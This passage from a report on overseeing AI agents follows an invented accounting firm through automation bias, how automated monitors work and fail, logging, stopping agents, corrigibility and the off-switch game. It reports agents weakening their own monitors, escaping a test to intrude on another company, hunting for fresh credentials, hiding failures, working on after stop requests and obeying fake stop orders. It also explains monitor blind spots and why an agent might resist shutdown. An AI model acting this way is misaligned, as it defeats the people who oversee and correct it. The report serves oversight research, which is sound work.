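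If the payments wait for approval, those 320 are delayed but the clients lose no money. But suppose someone has set the software to release any payment left unanswered for an hour, so that suppliers don't have to wait. A reviewer who takes the oldest payment first falls an hour behind after about 94 minutes. From then on, 53 payments an hour go out unread. By the end of the sixth hour, about 237 have gone out this way, and the clients have overpaid by more than $1 million.

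The queue can also serve as an alarm. With 80 large payments spread evenly over the day, 15 in one hour would almost never happen by chance, but the fault produces that many in 11 minutes. The firm could have its software halt all payments and phone someone once 15 large payments arrive within an hour. A reviewer who sees one payment at a time might take longer to realise that the whole system is faulty.

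The $2,000 threshold misses other errors. If a fault doubles a typical $500 payment, the resulting $1,000 payment is still too small to be reviewed, as is a $300 payment to the wrong supplier. The firm could catch some of these errors by checking a random sample of payments afterwards. Checking 40 payments a day would take 80 minutes. If an error affects 1% of payments, the sample has a 33% chance of including an affected payment on the first day and a 94% chance within a week.

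These calculations assume that a reviewer who looks at a wrong payment notices the mistake. In recent experiments, many people did not.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it can affect the first decision someone makes. *Approval fatigue* builds up with repetition, as people who answer many requests stop paying close attention to them. Checking takes effort and almost never reveals a problem, so people learn to approve by default. The invented firm's reviewers would see about 2,400 payments a month, nearly all of them correct.

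Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, possibly because a plan is easier to judge than a technical command in the middle of a job.

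Many users avoid approval requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users of its coding agent, Codex, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. The second choice saves clicks, but nobody looks at later actions of that type. Some users write permanent rules that are even broader. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of users within OpenAI let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

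Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer of its actions but interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's usage study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring the agent, and argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. This is plausible, but the data don't show how often people should have interrupted. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits if customers can leave it running. It acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test, so the pattern may not hold in fields such as finance.

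To test how well people review an agent's actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than a real developer, so their catch rate may be unusually low, but that doesn't explain why the rate fell so far during a session.

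People without a software background also approve actions they never asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group reviewed every action and approved 40% of the unrequested ones. In a second group, a model handled the safer actions and passed the rest to the participants, including all seven unrequested ones, of which they approved 46%. A third group first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group did worst, and about 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead.

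The rules failed mainly because participants rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. Participants who approved everything spent about eight seconds on each action, including the harmless ones. Some approvals may have been reasonable, since nearly everyone accepted a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but about a third also let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet. Nothing real was at stake, and Yan added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison between groups is less certain than the approval rates.

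A reviewer can also check carefully and still miss the problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the basic tests but contained an error. Participants had been told that these tests didn't cover everything, yet they found and fixed only 28 of 71 such errors. They were highly confident in 79% of the cases they missed. Those who caught an error spent 10.8 minutes on the task and those who didn't spent 5.8, though fixing the error presumably accounts for some of the difference.

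The advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and the beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For the invented firm, this suggests hiring a reviewer who knows bookkeeping over one who knows the software. Seeing a visible error made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. In a small sample, they fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

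### Keeping reviewers attentive

The EU AI Act expects people who oversee high-risk systems to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone may not be enough. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents gradually weakens the skills needed to oversee them. For example, a bookkeeper who no longer processes invoices may become worse at spotting a bad one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks. The person who approves an action also shouldn't benefit if it goes ahead.

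They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The hypothetical firm could add two mismatched payments to the 80 it reviews each day, and give a reviewer who misses them a break or more training. Its payment tool would have to block the planted payments even if a reviewer approved them. The firm could also track how long reviews take. If reviewers spend less and less time but approve the same share, they may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people try to score well on it.

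They also suggest that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's. In the invented firm, the reviewer could type in the amount from the invoice, and the software would compare it with the payment. This would catch a tenfold error even if the reviewer were tired, as long as the reviewer copied the amount correctly. It seems a better use of the reviewer's two minutes than deciding whether $5,000 looks right.

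In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of automation research, but they don't test these measures on people overseeing agents. Dissanayake and colleagues offer some indirect support for feedback. Their participants fixed 28% of hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how well their earlier solutions had worked. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

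### How automated monitors work and fail

An automated monitor checks an agent's actions and allows, blocks or reports them. It can be ordinary code that compares a payment with its purchase order, or a second AI model that evaluates actions that no written rule covers.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor of the second kind. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. For riskier actions, a model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If the model flags an action, it reviews that action again with longer reasoning. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read. This protects it from malicious instructions hidden there, but it also means the monitor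 can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as a job number, or made it up.

In tests, this monitor blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far in trying to help. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the monitor had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite their history. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

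OpenAI's monitor for Codex checks only actions that would leave the sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can work freely. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The monitor reviews the other 720 and denies seven. In four cases the agent finds a safer way to continue, so three reach the user. In tests with artificial examples, the monitor stopped 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of attacks of several types that used hidden instructions. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the monitor does not guarantee security, and that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

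A monitor designed this way could easily miss the fault in the invented firm. The payments look regular apart from the amount, and the monitor could not detect that error without the invoice. If it uses the same model as the agent, it may also misread the same decimal point. The rule that refuses any payment larger than its purchase order is cheaper and more reliable here. If a monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of the firm's payments, staff would have eight false alarms to sort out every day, which is manageable.

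Using both an automated monitor and a human reviewer may add less protection than it seems. In Anthropic's experiment, the human testers caught only six dangerous commands that the monitor missed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense if the reviewer knows the system and has only a few changes to examine, but the experiment didn't test reviewers under those conditions.

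In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them. An agent must therefore be unable to tamper with the monitor or the logs, just as it must be unable to tamper with a spending cap.

### What the logs should contain

A useful log lets someone follow an action from the original instruction to its result. For each payment, the example firm should record the time, the agent's identifier, the client, and the permission and version of the rules that applied. It should keep the invoice and purchase order the agent used, the exact request it sent and the bank's reply. It should also record the monitor's decision and, if a person reviewed the payment, who they were, what was on their screen, how long they took and what they decided. Without these review details, the firm can't tell whether a reviewer overlooked an error or never had a chance to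 see it.

Ordinary security logs usually show what happened but not why. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI’s Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions* reports that OpenAI also records users' prompts, approval decisions and network activity. An agent's own account, like the "confession" at PocketOS, can't supply the missing explanation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's summaries with the raw records, because agents sometimes conceal failures or misdescribe what they did.

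Different people need different parts of the log. According to Shi and DiFranzo, developers need the full sequence of steps, operators need current warnings, and auditors need the permissions and rules in force. An overcharged client needs to know only which payments affect it, who is responsible for them and how to get them corrected. One identifier for each payment should connect these views, which will also help if the log is later used as evidence.

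Public documents describe logging more often than ways to act on what the logs show. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical guides and other public documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring records, but only six clearly showed where someone could intervene before an action took effect, and only four showed an independent check of the result. Companies may have controls they don't publish. A log can't prevent harm unless a person or program reads it in time. The invented firm, for example, could log all 500 overpayments and not discover them until morning.

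### Oversight of agent teams

When several agents share a task, each may do its own part well while none checks the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one agent acted as project manager and eight wrote code. In one test, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to decide how far to put safety ahead of cost.

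Teams of agents generally put less weight on safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model in the study, software built by teams caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and between one and five with the two least capable. But in a second test, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't assume that a model that works safely alone will also do so in a team, or that a team that works safely on one task will do so on another.

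The researchers attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from studies of people who fail to help when others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed patients, or fix the problem when they did notice. In the sepsis test, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in the news test and consistent for only one model.

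Adding a group chat, having agents review each other's work and having the manager review everything didn't work reliably, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. In the sepsis test, telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and put one coding agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any file. In the sepsis test, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent. It also worked in the news test, except with one model, where it closed only part of the gap. All the models were from Anthropic's Claude family, so other companies' models may behave differently.

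Teams of agents also make monitoring harder. When an agent gives work to a sub-agent, its instruction looks like a request from the user to the sub-agent's monitor. Anthropic therefore has its monitor check the task when the main agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still visible. The monitor also checks the sub-agent's actions when the results come back, in case a malicious instruction misled the sub-agent while it was working.

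Suppose the invented firm used one agent to read invoices, another to match them to orders and a third to instruct the bank. If a decimal point shifted between the second agent and the third, each agent could complete its task and report success even though the payment was wrong. The firm should therefore check the amount that reaches the bank against the purchase order, after the last agent has acted. A safety agent is more useful for problems that nobody thought to write a check for. It needs the power to halt payments and the name of a person who will respond when it does.

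## Stopping an agent

After the hypothetical firm stops its agent, payments may keep leaving the clients' accounts. The agent may have scheduled some for later, handed work to sub-agents, or sent instructions that the bank has accepted but not yet carried out. The firm has to cancel the scheduled payments, stop the sub-agents, and withdraw the pending instructions, then check that no more payments go out.

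### The steps of a stop

The first step in stopping the payment agent is to withdraw the credential that lets it pay. Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that this works whatever the model produces. The firm needs a separate read-only credential so that its staff can still see which payments went out.

The firm needs to halt the agent's loop at almost the same moment. When a credential failed at PocketOS, the agent looked for another one, and a payment agent that loses access might do the same. The harness halts the loop by sending no more requests to the model and starting no more tools. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) compares checking for a stop once per step, which can let one more tool start, with checking before every tool and every request, which prevents this. The stop should also withdraw open approval requests. Otherwise, an employee working through the queue in the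 morning could approve a payment from a run that a colleague halted overnight.

Next, the firm cancels queued jobs, including timers and automatic retries. The system provider or the bank may hold some of these, so the firm needs a list of them before anything goes wrong. It also has to stop every sub-agent, which requires a record of which agent created which. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for reliable tracking of all the processes an agent has started or delegated. The firm should stop the agent that created the sub-agents first, so that it can't replace them.

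The last step is to check that activity has stopped. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a case in which the software confirms the cancellation, the agent's process exits and the initial token no longer works, but a message already in another company's queue can still trigger an action. In their simulations, a scheduled action still took effect when the controller only cancelled the task or only retired the authority behind it. The action failed once the receiving service also refused requests made under the old authority.

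The firm in this example should therefore compare its own log with the bank's list of accepted, pending and scheduled payments. Zhu and Wang allow three results: stopped, not stopped and unknown. If there is no response, an unknown result stays unknown. If the bank can't say whether it still holds scheduled payments, the firm should ask the bank to block outgoing payments from the accounts.

Commands to stop or pause an agent may not stop all of its actions. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In all six, an action could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Five of the frameworks can pause for a person's approval before an action, but in all five the pause held back only that action and not another that the agent had started in the same step. Across 1,000 randomly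 generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with a paused action went ahead during the pause.

In more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so the gap rarely mattered. Khan's remedy is to route every action through a separate gate, which added about a millisecond per action but can't stop actions that bypass it.

Sometimes the company running an agent doesn't know that the agent needs to be stopped. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. For the same reason, the bank in the invented case needs its own way to refuse payments.

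### Pause, slow-down, partial suspension and shutdown

After a full shutdown, the agent has to start again from the beginning. A pause saves the agent's place so that it can continue later. A slow-down keeps all the work going at a lower rate, and a partial suspension stops some of it while the rest continues. The table shows what each would do during the hypothetical tenfold fault, which costs $6,250 a minute at full speed.

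| Measure | What continues | Overpayment once in force | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-down to a tenth | Everything, with a payment about every seven minutes | $625 a minute | The harm continues |
| Pause | Nothing, but the agent's place is saved | None | Resuming too early, or paying twice |
| Partial suspension | Work that doesn't depend on the suspected fault | None if the diagnosis is right | Suspending the wrong part |
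| Full shutdown | Nothing | None | Lost work and interrupted services |

Slowing an agent down makes sense when the evidence is ambiguous and each error is small. Here, an hour of investigation with the agent running at a tenth of its normal speed would still cost $37,500.

*Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) warns that an interrupted workflow can't resume unless its state was saved. Khan found that, on resuming, LangGraph reruns the interrupted step from its start, so an action taken earlier in that step happens twice. Three other frameworks avoided this by storing completed work. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause as lasting until a stated condition is met, with an optional time limit after which the agent continues. The firm should omit that time limit for payments, as it should for approvals.

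### Holding only what depends on a disputed action

A partial suspension requires a map of what depends on what. *SCOPE-DT* (2026), a design for agents that work with software models of physical systems, keeps such a map and traces it back from whatever has become unreliable to find the actions affected. It then rechecks the conditions for each action and restricts only those that no longer meet them. Suppose the firm's rules allow a payment with either a matching purchase order or written approval from the client. If the purchase orders are corrupted, payments with written approval can continue. If the rules require both, all payments that relied on those orders have to wait.

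If a client disputes one invoice, the firm holds the payment, its bookkeeping entry and any report that counts the money as spent. The agent can keep reading other invoices and paying other clients' suppliers. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tested this pattern on shopping, travel and customer-support tasks. When a step failed partway through, the system kept the completed steps and stopped the failed step and everything that depended on it.

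Stopping a sub-agent is harder when clients share it. For example, a sub-agent may transcribe invoices for two clients, only one of whom has withdrawn permission. Stopping it would interrupt legitimate work for the other client, but letting it run might allow it to finish jobs for the client who withdrew. Zhu and Wang would let the sub-agent continue only under a permission that is sufficient without the withdrawn one. In practice, the firm would give it a new credential that covers only the other client.

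Partial suspension also depends on a correct diagnosis. If the firm blames one client's template, it might suspend only that client, which accounts for a tenth of the payments. If the fault is in the bank connection, the other nine-tenths continue and the overpayments still run at $5,625 a minute. When money is leaving this fast, the firm should pause all payments first, then release those it can show are unaffected. Reading and matching invoices can continue throughout.

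### Designing a safe state

Stopping an agent suddenly can itself cause harm. Perez compares it to shutting down a chemical plant, where cutting the power at the wrong moment can release the heat and pressure that the process was containing. Engineers therefore decide beforehand what state the plant should end up in and the order of steps to reach it. They commonly design the plant so that losing power or signal also moves it towards that state.

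Stopping the payment agent can leave a payment that the bank has made but the firm hasn't recorded, much like a half-finished reaction. After a restart, the agent would see the invoice as unpaid and pay it again. *SCOPE-DT* notes that withdrawing permission after an instruction has been sent doesn't reveal whether the action succeeded, failed or partly took effect. The firm should mark such a payment "unknown" and not retry it until the bank confirms what happened.

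Other people and systems may also depend on the agent. A supplier might be waiting for payment before releasing goods, or a client might have a tax bill due that day. This agent is in a safe state when no new payment can leave, every payment already started is marked as sent, unsent or unknown, the logs are intact, and a named employee can make urgent payments by hand.

Several design choices make this state easier to reach. The agent should record each payment before sending it and give it a unique number, so that the bank can reject a duplicate. The payment credential could also expire every five minutes unless a monitoring program renews it. If the monitor fails, the agent loses access within five minutes, which limits the overpayment from that point to about $31,250, but the outage also halts correct payments.

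### Measuring and rehearsing the stop

The firm should measure the time from the alert to the last payment the bank accepts, because an on-screen message that the agent has stopped may appear while the bank is still accepting its payments. Suppose a night-time rehearsal produces these times, and the firm has no cap that would halt the payments automatically.

| Stage | Minutes | Overpayment in a real fault |
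|---|---|---|
| Alert sent until someone answers | 12 | $75,000 |
| Checking that the fault is real | 6 | $37,500 |
| Finding someone with permission to stop the agent | 4 | $25,000 |
| Carrying out the stop | 1 | $6,250 |
| Payments already on their way | 2 | $12,500 |
| Total | 25 | $156,250 |

People take up 22 of the 25 minutes, so a faster stop button would save very little. Letting whoever answers the alert stop the agent without asking permission would save $25,000.

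Stopping first and checking afterwards would also be cheaper. Pausing for an hour by mistake delays about 83 payments. If one in ten incurs a $40 late fee, the mistake costs roughly $330, while one minute of the fault costs 19 times as much. The calculation would be different for an agent that a hospital or a power grid depends on.

People often fail to use an available stop control. Perez recounts the death of a man whose clothing caught in an escalator at a Boston-area station in February 2026. Riders passed for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling people to use these buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One case doesn't prove that the campaign made the difference, but it suggests that people need to know in advance that stopping the machine is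 their job.

Perez also had two language models classify reported incidents of AI harm. In 972 of the 1,213 incidents retained, nobody stopped the system while it was causing harm. In 340 of those, a stop was available but went unused. These figures are rough because the two models agreed in only about 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible, and the database may omit cases in which a quick stop prevented harm.

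A useful rehearsal includes the things that a simple stop misses. The hypothetical firm could use a test version of the bank's service to set up a delayed payment, a running sub-agent, an open approval request and a second credential, then check whether any of them is still active after the stop. It should hold some rehearsals at night without warning and at least one with the main dashboard unavailable. Each should include a restart, to check that no payment goes out twice. The slowest result matters more than the average, because a real fault may well happen in poor conditions.

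### Automatic triggers and unfamiliar situations

The firm could avoid most of those 25 minutes with an automatic stop. Gardhouse and colleagues object that such a kill switch works only if someone can anticipate and specify the events that should trigger it. An agent acting by itself in new situations will often do something nobody foresaw.

One reply is that a trigger can respond to a fault's effect, whatever the cause. Every possible cause of the tenfold fault raises the total paid, so the same hourly cap catches them all. The firm can set that cap from the amount it can afford to lose, without predicting what will go wrong.

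An expiring credential stops the agent unless something confirms that it may continue, so no one has to list every reason for stopping. Someone still has to decide what counts as confirmation. For example, a monitor that checks only payment totals will keep renewing the credential of an agent that pays the wrong suppliers.

An AI monitor or a person can also judge situations that no rule covers. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests letting automated overseers stop agents, because these overseers can react faster than people. It also suggests a procedure for resuming safely if the stop was unwarranted. Today's monitors can supplement fixed limits but make too many errors to replace them.

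These replies work well when harm builds up in a quantity that someone measures. They do little when the first action does all the damage, as at PocketOS, or when each step looks reasonable but the sequence is wrong. In those cases, Gardhouse and colleagues are right, and the firm has to rely on limiting in advance what the agent can do.

### Whether an AI system has reason to accept being stopped

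So far, the agent has interfered with being stopped only by accident, but a more capable system might resist deliberately. The usual argument is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, so a system that plans well has a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody gave it survival as a goal.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. The paper studies a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should do its job until someone presses the button, then shut down. It should neither prevent nor cause the press, and any agents it creates should obey the button too. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes an agent's decision to obey from the actual shutdown, which also requires its sub-agents to stop.

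Rewarding an agent for shutting down when asked is an obvious approach, but the size of the reward causes problems. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its normal work, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The agent can interfere to change that chance to either 10% or 90%, but doing so loses it one point from its work.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of being shut down by a button press. It earns 10 points if it keeps running, or 9 if it has interfered with the button, and interfering can change the chance of a press to 10% or 90%. If shutting down earns 2 points, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points on average. Making a press unlikely is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so the agent interferes to keep running. If shutting down earns 20 points, leaving the button alone is worth 15, but making a press likely is worth 0.1 ×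 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. The agent then has a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

At exactly 10 points, the agent gains nothing from either kind of interference. But an agent that scores the same whether or not anyone presses the button also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks, and Soares and colleagues want a corrigible system to repair it. They found no design that met all their requirements.

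*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. As Perez explains the result, no finite penalty can guarantee that the agent will never be better off disobeying, so the designer has to rank obedience above every other goal.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explores what would give a machine a reason to keep its off switch. In the paper's model, the machine aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

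This example uses invented numbers in the two-outcome version of the game from *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). The machine assigns an 80% chance that a batch of payments is right, which would be worth $100 to the human, and a 20% chance that it is wrong, which would cost the human $300. The human knows whether the batch is right.

| Choice | Batch is right (80%) | Batch is wrong (20%) | Expected value |
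|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $100 | −$300 | $20 |
| Switch itself off | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Propose and wait | $100 | $0 | $80 |

Waiting is worth $60 more than acting, because the human blocks the batch only when it is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine with this aim never does worse by waiting for a human who always chooses correctly, and that it does better if it assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

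The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether or not the batch is right, waiting is worth 80 − 140*e* dollars. This falls below the $20 from acting at once when *e* exceeds about 43%. If the machine is 99% sure that the batch is right, acting is worth $96 and waiting is worth 99 − 102*e* dollars, so an error rate of 3% is enough to make it bypass the human. If the machine is certain that the batch is right, any chance that the human will wrongly stop it gives it a reason to bypass them.

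Only wrongful stops have this effect. If a tired reviewer approves everything, waiting is worth $20, the same as acting at once. The machine gains nothing by avoiding the reviewer, but the review no longer protects the human.

### Thornley's shutdown problem and the evidence from current models

The philosopher Elliott Thornley reaches a less hopeful conclusion from more general assumptions, which Thorstad (2026) restates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Most of his six assumptions concern consistency, such as that an agent preferring A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The sixth is that the agent cares about what happens but not about whether it tampered with the button. Thornley proves that an agent meeting these assumptions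 will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

Thorstad replies that this doesn't show that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and these can outweigh its reasons to keep running. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. This preference explains why the dog obeys a request it has heard. It doesn't settle whether the dog would rather eat where it can't hear one, and agents that prevent the request are the harder part of the problem. Thorstad also objects that the proposed technical solutions make agents perform worse, so developers need to know how common resistance is before accepting them.

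Developers don't build language models around an explicit table of values, so these proofs don't directly predict what a current model will do. In tests, models usually stop when asked, but compliance varies with the model, the task and the wording of the request. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models, and none complied in every scenario. Some confirmed that the request was genuine but kept working, giving unfinished work as the reason. On the standard coding tasks, models that didn't comply mostly carried on without explicitly refusing, so a monitor has to check what an agent does after a stop request as well as what it replies.

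Agents can also be too ready to stop. When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking who sent a request, some models obeyed a fake stop request hidden in a file they were reading. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. The hypothetical firm should therefore let its agent verify stop requests, but keep a way to cut off payments that works whether or not the agent agrees.

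## Reversing what an agent has done

The hypothetical firm stops its agent after six hours of the tenfold fault, but by then the suppliers have received $2.25 million that the clients never owed them. The firm can correct its own books within hours, but it can't take the money out of the suppliers' accounts. It has to ask for it back, and some suppliers may have spent it.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

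An action is *reversible* if someone can restore exactly what was there before, *compensable* if a new action, such as a repayment, can offset most of the effect, and *irreversible* if neither is possible. The actions that Nannini and colleagues list as typical of agents, such as writing files, modifying databases and posting content, vary considerably in how fully someone can undo them.

| Action | Usual type | Remedy | What remains |
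|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file that has saved versions | Reversible | Restore the earlier version | Nothing, if nobody used the edited file |
| Changing a database entry | Reversible, if a record of the old value exists | Write the old value back | Decisions people made on the wrong entry |
| Overpaying a supplier | Compensable | Obtain a repayment or a credit | Delay, and whatever the supplier can't return |
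| Ordering unwanted goods | Compensable | Cancel the order or resell the goods | A fee or a lower resale price |
| Emailing a client's records to a stranger | Irreversible | Ask the stranger to delete them | The stranger has read them and may keep a copy |
| Giving a patient the wrong dose | Irreversible | Treat the patient and pay damages | The injury |

An action's type can change over time. If an agent posts the wrong price on a shop's website, the shop can restore the old price without harm until a customer orders. After that, it has to cancel the order or bear the loss. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that gave away a PlayStation 5 while running a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. The machine's owner could ask for the console back, but perhaps not after the recipient had sold it. When the invented firm lists its agent's actions, it should therefore note how long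 each one stays reversible and who might rely on it.

### Technical ways to undo an action

A *snapshot* is a copy of a system at one moment. Restoring it removes everything that happened since, including correct work. Suppose the fault begins at 2 a.m., staff discover it at 8 a.m., and they restore the firm's ledger from a midnight snapshot. The ledger now has no record of the 667 payments the bank made in those eight hours. If the agent restarts, it will pay those invoices again, at a cost of about $333,000, even if the fault has been repaired. Unique payment numbers prevent this only if the agent derives each number from the invoice, so that a second attempt to pay it has the same number. The firm also has to keep its snapshots where the agent can't delete them. PocketOS's backups were stored where its agent could.

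A *version history* stores each change separately, so staff can reverse one and keep the rest. It works well for documents and code, but less well when later work builds on an error. If an agent enters a wrong exchange rate and the month's reports use it, correcting the rate doesn't correct the reports that clients have already received.

With a *waiting period* for deletion, software hides an item immediately but erases it only after a set time, such as 30 days. This safeguard fails if nobody notices in time that the item is missing, if the agent can also permanently erase hidden items, or if the item can be deleted another way that skips the waiting period.

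*Delayed execution* holds an action for a set time, during which staff can cancel it. The fault overpays $375,000 an hour. If the firm holds every payment for *h* hours and discovers the fault after *t* hours, the overpayment that has left the accounts is:

$375,000 × (*t* − *h*), or nothing if *h* is at least *t*

If payments are held for two hours and the fault lasts six, the firm can still cancel $750,000 of the overpayments, but $1.5 million has already gone out. An eight-hour hold would have let the firm cancel all of them. Most supplier invoices can wait eight hours, so the longer hold would cause little disruption, but it protects the firm only if someone checks the queue before the hold ends.

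For actions that have already taken effect elsewhere, the remaining method is a series of *compensating actions*, usually in the reverse order of the original steps because later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose the agent moved $5,000 from a client's savings account to its current account, paid the supplier, and recorded the payment. To undo the error, the firm corrects the record to show that the supplier owes $4,500, collects the money, and then moves it back to savings. If the firm returned the money to savings before the supplier repaid it, it could overdraw the current account.

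A compensating action can fail too. The supplier may refuse to pay, or the software may lose its connection and send the same refund request twice. The firm also shouldn't assign the repair to the agent that caused the damage, because an agent that still multiplies amounts by ten would ask the supplier to return $45,000.

None of these methods deals with people who have already relied on the result. A supplier that receives $5,000 might take it for an advance and spend it on materials for the client's next order. Even if the firm corrects all its records, the supplier will have materials instead of the money, and the law will determine what it must return.

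### Rights to cancel and payment disputes

The simplest legal remedy is a right to cancel that the parties agreed beforehand, such as the one-week right in IMDA's example of a company that reviews its agents' purchases weekly. Ten days would be safer, because a purchase made just after one review isn't checked until the last day it can be cancelled. For overpayments, each client's contracts could require its suppliers to return any excess within five working days of a request. The invented firm isn't a party to those contracts, so it would have to persuade its clients to add the term.

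Without such a term, the payer may try to dispute the payment with the bank or card company. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, the outcome in the United States depends on how the money moved. For transfers from a consumer's bank account, Regulation E presumes that the consumer authorised the payment if they gave the agent their credentials, even if the agent did something they never intended. Lande (2026), however, warns in *New Reg E Liability* that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability under the same regulation.

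Consumers who pay by credit card have more options, because they can dispute charges for goods they did not accept or the seller did not deliver as agreed. The merchant usually bears the loss. Goodwin expects some buyers to claim a delivery failure when they simply dislike the agent's choice. A dispute is harder to call abuse if, for example, the agent booked a flight that meets every instruction but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and board the connection. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* adds that a retailer may not meet its duty to explain cancellation rights if it explains them only to the agent.

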